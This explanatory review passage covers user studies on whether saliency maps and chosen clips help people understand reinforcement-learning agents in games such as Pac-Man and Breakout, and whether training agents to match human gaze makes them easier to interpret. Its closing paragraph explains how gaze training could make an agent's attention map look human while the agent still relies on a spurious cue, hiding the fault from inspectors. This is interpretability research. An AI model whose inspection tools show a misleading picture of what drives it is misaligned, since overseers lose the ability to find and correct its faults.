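Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. According to *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), which reanalyses their data, participants watched an agent make 14 decisions and predicted each time which quarter of the map it would attack. Some saw saliency maps, some charts of the rewards the agent expected, some both and some neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber,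 Weitz and colleagues, 2020), which reviews earlier studies, reports that saliency maps gave participants no clear advantage in predicting the agent's decisions.

Huber and colleagues showed 133 participants short clips of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One agent learned from the normal score, one gained points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy and picked out the objects that mattered most to it. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. The choice of clips mattered more than adding saliency maps, which made no significant difference and which most participants did not mention using.

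The maps and clips also seemed useful for different things. Huber and colleagues report that saliency maps helped people notice that the agent relied on Pac-Man's own position, while well-chosen clips helped them see that it was trying to get the power pills. Much like a demonstrator's gaze, an agent's attention is therefore better evidence of which objects matter than of what the agent is trying to achieve.

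Greydanus and colleagues had more success when they showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout, the one that used hint pixels and a control. After watching ordinary videos, 11 students correctly judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 15 chose the other agent. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose correctly and 8 did not. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement could come from a second viewing. But many students noticed that one agent was attending to the hint pixels, so the maps probably helped. This was also an easy case, with one obvious cue unrelated to the game.

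### Agents trained to match gaze

The evidence that gaze-trained agents are easier to interpret is mostly selected pictures. The papers on CGL, GABRIL and GazeAct show examples in which the trained network's attention looks more human, but a gaze loss trains the network to produce that resemblance. Guo and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because their agents never received gaze data, so any resemblance to human attention came from learning to play.

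Perturbation saliency would be a better check on a gaze-trained agent because it measures changes in the agent's output, whereas the gaze loss acts on internal features or attention. If the agent's perturbation map is closer to human gaze than that of an otherwise identical agent trained without gaze, the loss has probably changed what the agent responds to. An experimenter would then need to test the agent's decisions by changing the scene. The robot's reach should follow the cup when it moves and stay the same when the pattern on the tablecloth changes. If the agent trained without gaze does equally well on both tests, the gaze loss has brought the map closer to human gaze without improving the decisions.

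GazeVLA provides the best existing evidence of this kind, from a test that moved the predicted gaze point to a different fruit. But GazeVLA's model uses that point as an input when choosing its movements, whereas the attention map in a model trained with a gaze loss may not directly affect the movements it chooses.

GABRIL's scores fell less than those of plain cloning when the action was printed on the screen as a number. The agents were also trained on images that included the number, so the comparison shows how well they learned despite it. Changing the number while a trained agent plays would show more directly how much its actions depend on it.

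A gaze loss could make an agent harder to inspect. The students in Greydanus and colleagues' survey recognised the worse agent because its saliency map highlighted the hint pixels. If training had shifted the map's highlights to the ball while the agent still relied on the hint, the map would have looked like human gaze and hidden the fault.
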